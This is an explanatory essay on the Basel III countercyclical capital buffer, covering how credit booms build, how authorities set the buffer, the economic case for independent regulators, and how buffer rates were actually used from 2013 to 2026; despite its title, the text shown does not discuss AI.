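# Do independent financial regulators restrain booms? The record of the countercyclical buffer and its lessons for AI

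## How credit booms and the countercyclical buffer work

On 19 October 1955 William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a speech to investment bankers in New York. The Federal Reserve had recently made borrowing more expensive, and Martin likened it to a chaperone who had "ordered the punch bowl removed just when the party was really warming up". The Cato Institute points out that he credited the image to a writer he did not name. The image has become the stock description of an official who restrains a boom while most people are still enjoying it. In another passage of the speech, which Equitable Growth's *Today's economic history* reprints, Martin defended the Federal Reserve's independence from "either private or political interests".

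Martin was speaking of interest rates. The Federal Reserve had been raising its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, and Time magazine reported that one increase that year took it to 2.5%, the highest in 21 years. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold when an authority raises the buffer rate and may use when the authority lowers it. The buffer changes how much of a bank's funding has to come from its owners, rather than the central bank's interest rate. Many governments gave the decision to central banks, regulators or committees, partly in the hope that these bodies would act in a boom when elected politicians would not. We can now judge whether they did from more than a decade of decisions, and the answer bears on whether a similar body could restrain AI development.

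### How a boom builds, and why losses follow

Suppose a property company buys an office building for £10m, using £2m of its own money and £8m from a bank. The price could fall by a fifth before the loan exceeded the value of the building. Office prices then rise by a quarter, so the building is worth £12.5m and the company's stake grows to £4.5m. The loan now looks very safe, and few borrowers anywhere default, because anyone in difficulty can sell at a profit. Competing banks see the same figures, so the bank offers to lend 90% of a building's value, up from 80%. The company raises its debt to £11.25m and spends the extra £3.25m on more property. Its rivals do the same, and the extra buying pushes prices up again.

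The margin of safety is now 10%, measured against a price that the lending has helped to raise. Suppose the building's price falls back to the original £10m. The company then owes £1.25m more than the building is worth, and if it cannot pay, the bank bears that loss. The bank would have lost nothing at that price on the original loan, but the company's borrowing has since risen with the building's price.

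The reversal can start when interest rates rise, a large borrower fails, or buyers run out. Companies that cannot renew their loans then have to sell assets, in what economists call fire sales. These sales push prices down further, which leaves more borrowers unable to renew their loans and forces them to sell too.

Banks then lose capital. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold all its assets and repaid its depositors and other lenders, so losses come out of capital first. Regulators state capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily. A £100m loan with a weight of 50%, for example, counts as £50m. The Basel Committee's international rules require a bank to have common equity, the most reliable form of capital, of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and a further 2.5% as a "conservation buffer" for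 ordinary bad times.

For a bank with £200bn of risk-weighted assets, those two layers come to 7%, or £14bn. If the bank holds exactly that and loses £1bn, the rules allow it to dip into the conservation buffer but limit its dividends and bonuses when it does, and banks are often reluctant to do so. To get back to 7% without new money from shareholders, the bank would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets by about £14bn. One bank can do this without much harm to others, but if most banks do it in the same year, sound businesses lose their credit too, some of them default, and the banks lose more. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, the chapter of the international standard that contains the countercyclical buffer, gives this "vicious circle" as the reason for building extra capital while risks are growing.

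*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis 2014), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that serves central banks, describes a "financial cycle" in credit and property prices. This cycle is longer and swings more widely than the business cycle, and its peaks coincide with banking crises more often than not. The paper traces the underlying idea to the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Wezel 2019) cites work by Jordà and colleagues which found that the economic cost of a crisis depends on how much debt people ran up in the boom before it.

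### The buffer and where it sits

For an individual bank, lending against rising prices is profitable and shrinking after a loss is prudent, so a supervisor who checks banks one at a time might find little to object to. Macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system, exists because such decisions can be dangerous in combination even when no single one is. In 2009 the Group of 20 large economies asked regulators for rules that would make banks build up resources in good times and draw them down in bad ones. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank regulators agree on international standards, responded in December 2010 with Basel III, a package of rules that included the countercyclical capital buffer.

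The buffer sits on top of the two layers already described. An authority can set it from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, or higher if it chooses, and banks must meet it with common equity. A bank that falls short can keep lending and taking deposits, but it must retain a growing share of its profits as its capital falls towards the minimum. When its capital is just above the minimum, it cannot pay dividends, buy back shares or pay discretionary bonuses.

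### From credit to a rate

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives authorities a common starting point for choosing the rate. The calculation has three steps. The authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial businesses by national income. Next it subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio, which leaves the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points. Then it turns the gap into a rate:

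- if the gap is 2 or less, the rate is 0;
- if the gap is between 2 and 10, the rate is 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8, in per cent;
- if the gap is 10 or more, the rate is 2.5%.

If a country's private credit is 156% of national income and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points, and the guide gives a buffer of 2.5 × (6 − 2) / 8 = 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that lends only in that country and has £200bn of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £2.5bn of capital. Each further percentage point on the gap would add £625m, up to a total of £5bn.

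"Credit" here includes bonds and loans from lenders other than banks. The Committee reasoned that banks can suffer from excess credit they did not supply, and that a broad measure does not reward them for moving loans off their books. But the buffer requirement applies only to banks, so a boom financed by other lenders can raise the measure without requiring those lenders to hold more capital.

The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a statistical procedure that draws a smooth line through past data. Economists who study business cycles usually set its smoothing parameter at 1,600 for quarterly figures, but the Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. The Committee's version also uses only the data that an authority would have had at the time. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) shows that the resulting gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the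 credit ratio over the previous sixteen quarters, so it roughly measures how far debt has outgrown income in four years.

The case for using the credit gap rests on how well it has predicted crises. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators, including credit growth, house prices and the share of income spent on debt payments, across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. They scored each on how well it traded off correct warnings against false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The credit gap did best at horizons of two to five years before a crisis, which is about how long an authority needs for its decision to have any effect.

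Repullo and Saurina objected in 2011 that the credit-to-GDP gap tends to rise when growth is weak, because a fall in GDP pushes the ratio up. An authority that followed the gap could therefore end up demanding more capital in a recession. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the gap's correlation with growth was negative but tiny, at −0.08 across 53 countries, and indistinguishable from zero once they excluded crises and periods when the gap was too low to call for a buffer. The objection therefore doesn't hold on average, but an authority could still face a rising gap in a recession, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis concede that raising the requirement then "may meet with stiff political resistance".

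Wezel reviews two further problems that seem harder to dismiss. Edge and Meisenzahl found that later revisions to the American gap could be as large as the gap itself, mostly because the end of a trend is hard to estimate until more data arrive. An authority may therefore measure a gap of 6 today and learn years later that it was closer to zero. A wide gap also does not always signal a crisis. Detken and colleagues counted 18 European Union countries where the gap had exceeded 10 when no crisis was under way or approaching. Wezel also notes that the Committee never explained in much detail how it chose the thresholds of 2 and 10.

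The Committee accepted much of this from the start. Its original guidance says that the measure "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times", and tells authorities to use judgement and look at other evidence, such as asset prices and surveys of lending conditions. The Basel Committee's current text, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps that sentence almost unchanged. An authority may therefore set zero when the formula gives 1.25%, or the reverse, provided it explains why. Because the formula is only a guide, it matters much more who holds the power to decide than it would if the formula were binding.

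### Notice, release and foreign banks

A decrease in the buffer takes effect at once, but an authority normally announces an increase up to 12 months ahead, so that banks can retain profits or issue shares instead of cutting loans to comply. Because of this delay, the authority has to decide on an increase while the boom still looks healthy. If it waits for clear signs of strain, the increase may take effect after the credit cycle has turned. For this reason the Committee recommends a review at least every quarter, and some countries now hold a "neutral" rate above zero even in normal times.

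Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the credit gap works best for deciding when to build up the buffer. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, are better for deciding when to release it, because they move as distress begins. The Committee warns against relying on spreads alone, since they can jump for unrelated reasons. It also advises an authority that releases the buffer to say how long the release will last, because a bank that expects the requirement back within months has little reason to lend the money.

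If a country's buffer covered only domestic banks, foreign banks could undercut them and take over the lending. The Basel rules deal with this through reciprocity. When one country sets a rate, regulators elsewhere apply it to their own banks' lending there. Each bank's requirement is an average of national rates, weighted by how much of its private-sector lending is in each country. If a bank has 60% of that lending in a country with a rate of 2% and 40% in a country with a rate of 0.5%, its own rate is 1.4%, which applies to all its risk-weighted assets. If those assets total £200bn, it must hold £2.8bn of capital for the buffer. Members of the Basel Committee must apply each other's rates up to 2.5% and may choose whether to apply any amount above that.

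Reciprocity is an unusual arrangement that lets one country act on a boom without putting its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones or needing a treaty body's approval. But it is an agreement among bank regulators, so it doesn't cover a pension fund or a private lending fund that makes the same loan.

### Two aims

An authority might raise the buffer to help banks bear losses and keep lending when the boom ends, or to slow the boom itself. The Basel Committee calls the first the "primary aim" and the second a "positive side benefit". It adds that authorities should not use the buffer to manage asset prices or the economic cycle.

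This may be because the buffer adds little to the cost of borrowing. Suppose a bank's shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and its other funding costs 4%. With a buffer of 1.25%, the bank must fund £1.25 more of every £100 of risk-weighted lending with shareholders' money, which costs it about 7.5 pence a year. Even if the bank passes all of that on, the loan rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who expects property to gain 10% in a year will hardly notice. These returns are made up, and a bank short of capital may ration loans as well as raise rates, so the buffer can restrain lending more than this example suggests.

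The same £2.5bn has a much larger effect in a downturn. If the bank with £200bn of risk-weighted assets loses £2.5bn and has no countercyclical buffer, it must cut those assets by about £36bn to keep its capital ratio at 7%. If it has built the buffer and the authority releases it, the bank can absorb the whole loss without shrinking.

National authorities mostly follow the Committee's ranking. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) surveys 33 advanced economies and identifies six (Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Sweden and the United Kingdom) whose authorities expressly say they do not intend to use the buffer to lean against a boom. France names it as a secondary goal, and Australia mentions both aims without ranking them. Martin's chaperone is thus an imperfect model for most of these authorities. Their official job is closer to making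 sure that banks can withstand the bust, and they can do that job well even if the boom never slows down.

### Who sets the rate

The Basel rules leave each country to choose the body that decides. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer recorded the choices as they stood in 2020:

| Body that set the rate | Countries (of 33) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank, through its board | 20 | Ireland, Italy, United States |
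| Committee inside the central bank | 2 | Iceland, United Kingdom |
| Committee outside the central bank | 2 | Finland, France |
| Financial regulator | 6 | Australia, Germany, Sweden |
| Government | 3 | Denmark, Norway, Poland |

Norway has since moved the decision to its central bank. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, found a similar pattern across a wider group of 58 countries. The central bank most often held the power to set the buffer rate, followed by the bank regulator. A financial stability committee, which monitors risks to the whole system and usually includes several agencies, set the rate in only two countries, and a finance ministry or the government set it in four.

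Central banks, bank regulators and elected governments each have some claim to the job of setting the buffer. Central banks employ economists who track credit and national income, and bank regulators know the banks and already set their capital requirements. Elected governments can answer to voters for a decision that may make it harder to buy a house.

The body that sets the buffer rate is often not the only one that influences it. In Germany, the regulator sets the rate, but the central bank supplies analysis to a committee that can recommend a figure. In Denmark, a minister sets the rate with advice from an expert council. Finance ministries are also involved in many countries where they do not set the rate. Of the 47 countries in Edge and Liang's sample that had a financial stability committee, the finance ministry sat on the committee in 40 and chaired it in 25.

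## The theory of why an independent body should decide

Finance ministries sit on many of these committees, which looks odd if the purpose was to keep elected politicians away from the decision. The argument for keeping politicians away comes from monetary policy, where economists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to explain how a government that disliked inflation could still keep causing it.

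### The argument from monetary policy

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A country would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth building dams to protect them. If the government announces that it will never build dams, people can predict that it will change its mind when enough of them have moved in. So they build houses, and the government pays for the dams. The government has made the best available decision at each step, but the country is worse off than if a law had banned building on the plain.

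In their model of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, for instance because workers have already agreed their wages for the year. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the natural rate is 5% and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose also that the government rates the harm from each point of unemployment at 8, and the harm from inflation of x% at x²/2.

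| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 32 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 48 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 56 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does better by breaking it, with a loss of 32 rather than 40. People foresee this and expect 4% inflation. The government's best choice is then to deliver 4%, because keeping inflation at zero would push unemployment to 7%. The loss is 48, because unemployment is the same as if people had believed the promise and the government had kept it, but inflation is 4% instead of zero. If the government had been unable to break its promise, the loss would have been 40.

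Kydland and Prescott stress that this failure is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker takes the whole future into account. The failure also does not depend on divisions in society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that they found it even where all households are identical.

Barro and Gordon (1983) asked whether a government's concern for its reputation could replace a binding rule. Suppose that people who have been fooled expect 4% inflation for one year and then trust the government again. If the government breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 8 this year and loses 8 the next, so it will break the promise if it cares even slightly less about next year than this one. A promise of 1% is easier to keep. Breaking it gains 4.5 now and loses 7.5 next year, so the government will keep it unless it cares much less about next year. Reputation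 therefore helps, but it isn't enough to achieve the best outcome, zero inflation.

Rogoff (1985) proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A central banker who counts each point of unemployment as a loss of 4 instead of 8 would choose 2% inflation. People would then expect 2%, and the public's loss, still counting each point of unemployment as 8, would fall from 48 to 42. Rogoff also warned against going too far, because a central banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing for employment after an economic shock. The proposal works only if the government cannot overrule the central banker later, which is the economic case for independence.

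### What changes with a credit boom

*Capital Regulation and Credit Fluctuations*, by Gersbach and Rochet, gives a reason to restrain credit booms. In its model, banks lend too much when firms are productive and too little when they are not. A stricter capital requirement in good times corrects this and raises expected output. But a government has most to lose by tightening in good times. *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) cites Gersbach and Rochet for the point that politicians have strong incentives to urge regulators not to cut short an expansion before an election, because voters punish a contraction of credit.

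Some of this resembles the flood plain example, because a bank that expects the government to rescue it in a crisis can lend more freely now, much as the householder builds on low ground. *Time Consistency*, from the economics site Money and Banking, therefore includes prudential regulation among its three examples, alongside monetary and tax policy. Releasing the buffer creates a smaller problem of the same kind, because the authority may be tempted to break its promise to keep the requirement low once banks have made the loans.

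Most of the argument about booms, though, concerns the short-sightedness that Kydland and Prescott set aside. A government that tightens loses support before the next election, and the benefit may come under a later government. This problem involves no broken promise, and it would disappear if voters and ministers were patient enough. Delegation can still help because officials may have a longer horizon than ministers, which is a simpler reason than the one in the inflation model.

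*Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) models politicians who understand the danger but loosen the rules anyway. It assumes that some politicians are incompetent and that the electorate is polarised. Competent politicians then take risks with regulation as a signal to voters, which makes the rules looser in booms than they should be. Better advice to ministers would not solve this, since the competent ones already know the risk.

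### A worked example

Suppose that tightening costs 1 now, in more expensive loans and lost sales, and avoids an expected loss of 3 later. A government that will face voters before the loss arrives might give that loss a weight of 0.3. The benefit of tightening is then 0.9, which is less than the cost, so the government does not tighten. A body with the same facts and forecast, but whose members serve long terms and never stand for election, might give the loss a weight of 0.9. The benefit is then 2.7, so it tightens.

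The example so far assumes that the body's officials face no personal consequences, but they may well be blamed for their decisions. Suppose the expected loss of 3 arises because a crisis would cost 30 and tightening cuts its chance from 20% to 10%. If the body tightens in ten such booms, on average eight would have ended quietly anyway, one ends quietly because the body acted, and one still ends in a crisis. In nine of the booms, the public sees officials make credit more expensive and no crisis follow, and nobody can tell which of the nine would have ended in a crisis otherwise. In the tenth, the public sees them make credit more expensive and fail to prevent a crisis.

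If the officials give this criticism a weight of 1, they still tighten, because 2.7 is more than 2. If they give it a weight of more than 1.7, they do not tighten, just like the government. This is inaction bias, the tendency to put off tightening because its harms are visible now, while its benefits are uncertain and come later. Independent officials do not need to win elections, but they are still exposed to criticism from the press and parliamentary committees.

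Blame can also lead officials to tighten, if they expect the public to hold them responsible for a crisis. Officials who count the criticism for tightening as 2 are 0.3 short of acting. Tightening makes a crisis 10 percentage points less likely, so at a weight of 0.9 they would tighten only if they expected blame of more than about 3.3 for a crisis. They may not expect that much, because many of them could have left office by then, and those who remain can say that hardly anyone saw the crisis coming.

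DNB, the Dutch central bank, cites the Netherlands as a case of reluctance to act. Mortgage debt there grew from the mid-1990s until it exceeded a year's national income. Policymakers recognised that generous tax relief was feeding the boom but left the relief in place. Elected politicians decide tax relief, so the Dutch case fits the government in the example better than the independent body.

### Which tasks suit officials

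Schoenmaker (2014), in *Macroprudentialism*, concluded that macroprudential policy needs "complete independence from short-term political pressures", along with arrangements for democratic accountability. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a two-part study by Alesina and Tabellini (2007 and 2008), supports delegating only some tasks to officials. It compares a politician who wants to be re-elected with an official who wants to look competent. The official does better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, and at tasks where short-term thinking or a wealthy lobby would distort a politician's choice. The politician does better where society's preferences are uncertain and may shift, or where someone has to compensate the losers.

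The buffer has features on both sides of that line. It is technical, its benefits come late, and the banks subject to it have money and lobbyists. But it may stop some people from borrowing, and a bank regulator cannot compensate a family that cannot get a mortgage, whereas a government could offer a grant or a tax cut.

Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, asks why an unelected official would stick to the goal, a question that the commitment models skip. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, builds on Alesina and Tabellini to argue that officials keep to a mandate if doing so earns them the esteem of the public and their peers, and if they value that esteem above popularity or their next job. In the worked example, esteem would raise an official's weight to 0.9. However, people can award esteem only for something they can see. Inflation figures come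 out every month, while a crisis that never happened appears in no statistics. Esteem is therefore likely to be a weaker motive for restraining credit booms than for controlling inflation.

Tucker also rejects the common view that expertise is reason enough to insulate a body from politics. Experts could simply publish their advice and let ministers decide, as Tucker points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. The better reason is that an insulated body can commit to a goal that has wide support. In the book *Unelected Power* (2018), from which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the list, Tucker would allow such delegation only after wide public debate and only under seven conditions:

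1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. The government has trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the tools to work, and experts outside the agency can assess them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about who holds political power.
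6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency's conduct and the arrangement itself.
7. Society can bestow the esteem that binds officials to the goal.

An inflation target can come close to meeting all seven conditions. Curbing credit booms easily meets some of them, since financial crises do serious harm to society and governments have trouble committing to restraint. The serious objections to delegating this task concern its goal, the tools used and the people who would lose out.

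### The case against delegation, and the replies

Financial stability has no agreed measure, so nobody can check it against a target the way they can check inflation against 2%. Tucker writes that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". Müller argues that a vague target may itself leave officials unwilling to tighten before an election.

Tucker replies that legislators should set a limit on how often they will tolerate a severe crisis. Money and Banking, which assessed the Federal Reserve against the seven conditions, suggests a target based on how far national income might fall in a bad outcome. Either would give officials a firmer goal. But severe crises are rare, and an authority told to allow no more than one in fifty years could neglect its job for a decade without anyone being able to prove it. The credit-to-GDP gap is easier to check, but an authority may have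 good reasons to depart from the Basel formula, so the gap cannot show whether the authority has failed.

The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, calls the conditions "demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied". According to the review, Tucker accepts that legislatures almost never specify a goal clearly, and he does not treat every shortfall as a reason to refuse delegation. This seems reasonable, but it weakens the conditions as a test. Someone still has to judge when a goal is too unclear to delegate, and the conditions give little help with that.

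The tools' effects are also uncertain. Money and Banking finds that economists are still far from predicting how much a macroprudential measure will change the outcome. It nonetheless judges the commitment argument for an independent central bank "compelling" for financial resilience as well as inflation, and warns that elected officials have short horizons. A minister would also have to use the same imperfect tools.

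Limits on credit also create visible losers. *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation* (2022) describes macroprudential policy as "more explicitly and conspicuously distributional than monetary policy", because it steers credit away from some areas and towards others. A rise in interest rates hurts nearly all borrowers at once, but a cap on mortgages relative to house prices falls mainly on people without savings or wealthy parents. They may reasonably ask why nobody they elected made the decision. This objection is weaker for the countercyclical buffer, which applies to a bank's lending in general and may add very little to the price of any single loan. A country could therefore sensibly let independent officials set the buffer and keep mortgage caps under closer parliamentary control.

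Elected politicians can also undo some of the restraint by other means. Müller notes that taxes and housing subsidies can offset limits on credit, which would make independence less useful for setting those limits than for monetary policy. In Ireland, near the height of the housing boom, the government went into the 2007 election promising to cut the tax on first-time buyers, which even a central bank with full control of its own tools could not have stopped.

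The last objection is that the new task could harm the central bank's other work. Governments often gave it the task in the hope that its success against inflation would lend credibility to its decisions on credit. Chwieroth and Danielsson (2013) argue in *Political challenges of the macroprudential agenda* that a fuzzy goal and political pressure over credit could instead undermine the bank's independence on interest rates. The political economist Andrew Baker makes a similar argument, summarised by the research institute Bruegel, that trying to take the politics out of financial regulation may bring politics into the central bank. His answer is that the policy needs a social purpose that the public finds plausible. Tucker's answer is to give each task its own committee, with most members serving on only one. The United Kingdom has separate committees for interest rates and financial stability,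 though they share some members so that they coordinate.

### Delegating to get action, or to be seen to act

In all of these arguments, delegation is a way to get better decisions. Political scientists call this functional delegation, in which politicians hand over a power because they expect a benefit, such as expert judgement, a credible commitment, or someone else to take the blame for an unpopular choice. *The symbolic politics of delegation* (Lombardi and Moschella, 2016) argues that this does not fully explain what happened after 2008, when governments gave financial regulators more responsibility even though public trust in them had fallen.

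Their alternative is symbolic delegation, in which politicians create a body to show voters that they have repaired a failure. This differs from shifting blame because the politicians want credit for acting. Lombardi and Moschella traced the debates behind three new bodies: the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In all three, they found politicians worrying that before the crisis no one had been responsible for the system as a whole. The British minister Mark Hoban promised in 2010 that "never again can someone ask who's in charge and get no answer".

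The American case fits this account best. An early plan would have made the Federal Reserve the main regulator of systemic risk, as one might expect from politicians who wanted expertise and independence. By October 2009 Congress had turned against the idea, partly out of anger at how the Federal Reserve had used its emergency powers. Congress instead created a council with ten voting members, chaired by the treasury secretary. The council can recommend stricter rules to other regulators, but they may refuse if they explain why.

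The evidence from speeches is weaker than it looks, because a politician who sincerely wanted expert decisions would also talk in public about accountability and past mistakes. Lombardi and Moschella found functional reasons in the debates too. George Osborne, who became Britain's finance minister in 2010, argued that only independent central banks had the knowledge and authority for the job. The two researchers also say their account explains why governments created the bodies, but not the powers each one received. For example, the British committee can direct regulators to act, unlike the American council.

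The committees' later actions may reveal more about why politicians delegated to them. Edge and Liang set out what to expect under each motive. If politicians delegated for functional reasons, they should have given the committees strong powers, and policy should be better as a result. If they did so for symbolic reasons, the committees might or might not have powers, but should have little or no influence on policy. Edge and Liang class only 13 committees in their sample as relatively strong, based on whether each had a basis in law, a designated chair, a voting process and some means of getting action. They have tested the predictions against decisions on the buffer.

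The two motives can coexist in one body. A minister may create a committee mainly to reassure voters, and its officials may then take the job seriously, especially if the public knows whom to blame for the next crisis. But symbolic delegation gives the minister a reason to stay visibly involved, which may help explain why finance ministries chair so many of the committees, even though the commitment argument implies that they should not.

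## How often authorities raised the buffer, 2013 to 2026

Edge and Liang found that 55 of the 58 countries they studied had a framework for using the countercyclical buffer, and that 14 of those had used it by May 2019. Only Hong Kong, Norway and Sweden had a rate above zero in 2015. Others followed as the economic expansion continued, but by 2019 only six countries had a rate above 1%.

*Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, looked at a wider group of countries just before the pandemic. It found that 17 had a rate above zero, while 66, including the United States, Japan, Indonesia and South Africa, had a framework but had left the rate at zero. The table shows the rates of the 17 and what happened to them in 2020.

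| Rate before the pandemic | Cut to zero in 2020 | Kept some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Sweden | Norway (kept 1%) |
| 2% | Denmark, Iceland, Nepal, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Hong Kong and Slovakia (1%), Czech Republic (0.5%) |
| 1.5% | none | Bulgaria (0.5%) |
| 1% | Ireland, Lithuania | none |
| 0.5% | Belgium, France | Luxembourg (0.5%) |
| 0.25% | Germany | none |

These rates include increases that authorities had announced but not yet brought into force, and Switzerland's applied only to mortgages. A simple count gives Germany's 0.25%, which no bank ever had to meet, the same weight as Sweden's 2.5%. It also leaves out other tools, such as caps on mortgages, and does not separate timid authorities from those that had no boom to restrain.

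The average credit gap was lower in countries that used the buffer than in the rest. Edge and Liang report an average of −7.9 percentage points where the buffer rate was above zero and −6.3 where it was zero. The Basel formula gives a rate of zero for gaps like these, so countries that used the buffer typically required more capital than the formula would have.

### The releases of 2020

When the pandemic closed much of the world economy in March 2020, authorities released the buffer quickly. Eleven of the 17 cut it to zero, and only Luxembourg left it unchanged. Some economists had worried that bank supervisors, who want each bank to keep its capital, would resist a release, but Miettinen and Nier found no sign that they delayed it. Inaction bias applies to tightening, since hardly anyone objects to a release in a crisis.

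The bigger problem was that most authorities had little to release. Darracq Pariès, Fahr and Kok had warned of this in 2019 in *Macroprudential space and current policy trade-offs in the euro area*. Just before the pandemic, 7 of the 19 euro countries had announced a rate above zero. Italy, Spain and the Netherlands had not. Of the two largest economies, Germany had announced 0.25% and France 0.5%. If the bank in the earlier examples, with £200bn of risk-weighted assets, had lent only in Sweden, the release would have freed £5bn of capital. If it had lent only in France, the release would have freed at most £1bn. In Germany it would have freed nothing, because the German authority cancelled the increase before it took effect.

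Authorities that had no countercyclical buffer to release eased other rules for banks. Some lowered the conservation buffer, which is not meant to be released under the Basel rules. Others relaxed the standards for when a bank must recognise a loan as bad. Miettinen and Nier object that this can hide a bank's losses from its lenders.

Bergant and Forbes found that a shortage of buffers was the main limit on how far countries could ease. Countries that had tightened more before the pandemic, and eased more during it, suffered less financial and economic stress. Some of that difference may be due to better economic management rather than the buffers, since governments that prepare for one kind of trouble have often prepared for others.

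### What European authorities responded to

If authorities had followed the Basel guide, their rates would have moved with the credit gap. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, tested this for the European Union, Norway and Iceland between 2015 and 2023. For each country and quarter, they compared the rate the authority announced with the rate the formula would have given two quarters earlier, because credit figures arrive late. They had 709 observations from 29 countries.

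If authorities had followed the guide, regressing the announced rate on the formula's rate would give a coefficient of about 1. Döme and Sigmund estimated −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding a four-quarter delay or replacing the formula's rate with the credit gap did not change the result.

Döme and Sigmund then tried the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) recommends alongside the gap, including growth in loans to households and businesses, house prices relative to national income, the current account and bank leverage. None had a significant effect in the basic version of the model. They conclude that authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the ESRB's list.

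The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, but the test of the guide also has a weakness. The formula gave a rate of zero in at least three-quarters of the observations, so the data contain few cases in which an authority could have raised the buffer by following it.

Among the ESRB's indicators, household lending becomes significant once the model includes either how countries fund bank supervision or whether they keep a buffer in normal times. In the version that includes the buffer policy, an extra ten percentage points of household loan growth over two years is associated with a buffer rate a quarter of a percentage point higher. That version covers only 20 countries and mostly compares them with one another, not with their own past. But the result fits Edge and Liang's finding that countries were more likely to use the buffer after rapid credit growth, while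 the credit gap made no difference. Authorities probably responded to lending, but not to the credit gap, which is the Basel Committee's measure of it.

Authorities also announced higher buffer rates overall than the formula implied, averaging 0.30% in Döme and Sigmund's data compared with 0.16% for the formula. Both averages are low, but they don't fit a simple account in which officials ignored repeated signals from the formula to tighten.

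Two other things predicted rates much better than credit did. Countries with a policy of keeping the buffer above zero in normal times had rates about one percentage point higher than the others. This is nearly true by definition, so it explains little about why some countries adopted the policy. Rates were also about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points higher where banks contributed nothing to the cost of their supervision, and Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may gain influence over supervisors they fund. But that group has only seven countries, including Sweden and the Czech Republic, which both had high rates before the pandemic. The result may reflect something else about those two countries.

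Döme and Sigmund also calculated what the formula would have required before the 2008 crisis, when the buffer did not exist. They applied the formula's rate for each EU country to the risk-weighted assets of that country's banks, which gave €166bn of extra capital at the start of 2004 and €287bn at the end of 2006. EU governments spent about €240bn on supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017, so the end-2006 buffer could in principle have covered all of it.

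Döme and Sigmund acknowledge that the €287bn is an upper bound. It assumes that banks would have added the full requirement to the capital they already held, and that the requirement would not have slowed lending. The comparison also pools capital across the continent, although capital in a Spanish bank could not have absorbed losses at a bank elsewhere. Germany, where the state rescued several large banks, is not on their list of crisis-hit countries where the formula called for a buffer. The list does include Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, where authorities following the formula would have begun tightening well before the crash.

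### The neutral rate

The pandemic, a crisis that no credit boom had caused, led more authorities to adopt a neutral rate that keeps the buffer above zero even in normal times. A few countries, including the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, had done so before 2020. In September 2022, the Basel Committee announced that it supported any country that chose this approach. Miettinen and Nier list 24 adopters as of January 2025, with neutral rates ranging from 0.5% in Cyprus, Greece and the United Arab Emirates to between 2% and 2.5% in Iceland. Half had chosen 1%.

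As Miettinen and Nier describe it, the authority would raise the rate to the neutral level in normal times, preferably while banks are profitable enough to meet the requirement from earnings. It would raise the rate further if lending or asset prices started to look dangerous. After releasing the buffer in a crisis, it would leave the rate low until banks had recovered.

The size of the neutral rate depends more on how fragile existing borrowers are than on how fast credit is growing. A country where most mortgages have variable interest rates, or where many companies have borrowed in foreign currency, has reason to choose a higher neutral rate. Miettinen and Nier suggest setting the rate using stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in an imagined recession. For countries without good credit data, they suggest a simpler buffer with only two settings, the neutral rate and zero.

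The main argument for a neutral rate is that it provides insurance against shocks like the pandemic, which nobody predicted from credit figures. An authority can't release a buffer that it never built. The conservation buffer is a poor substitute, partly because investors may see a bank that draws on it as weak. If the authority lowers the countercyclical requirement for every bank at once, no single bank attracts suspicion.

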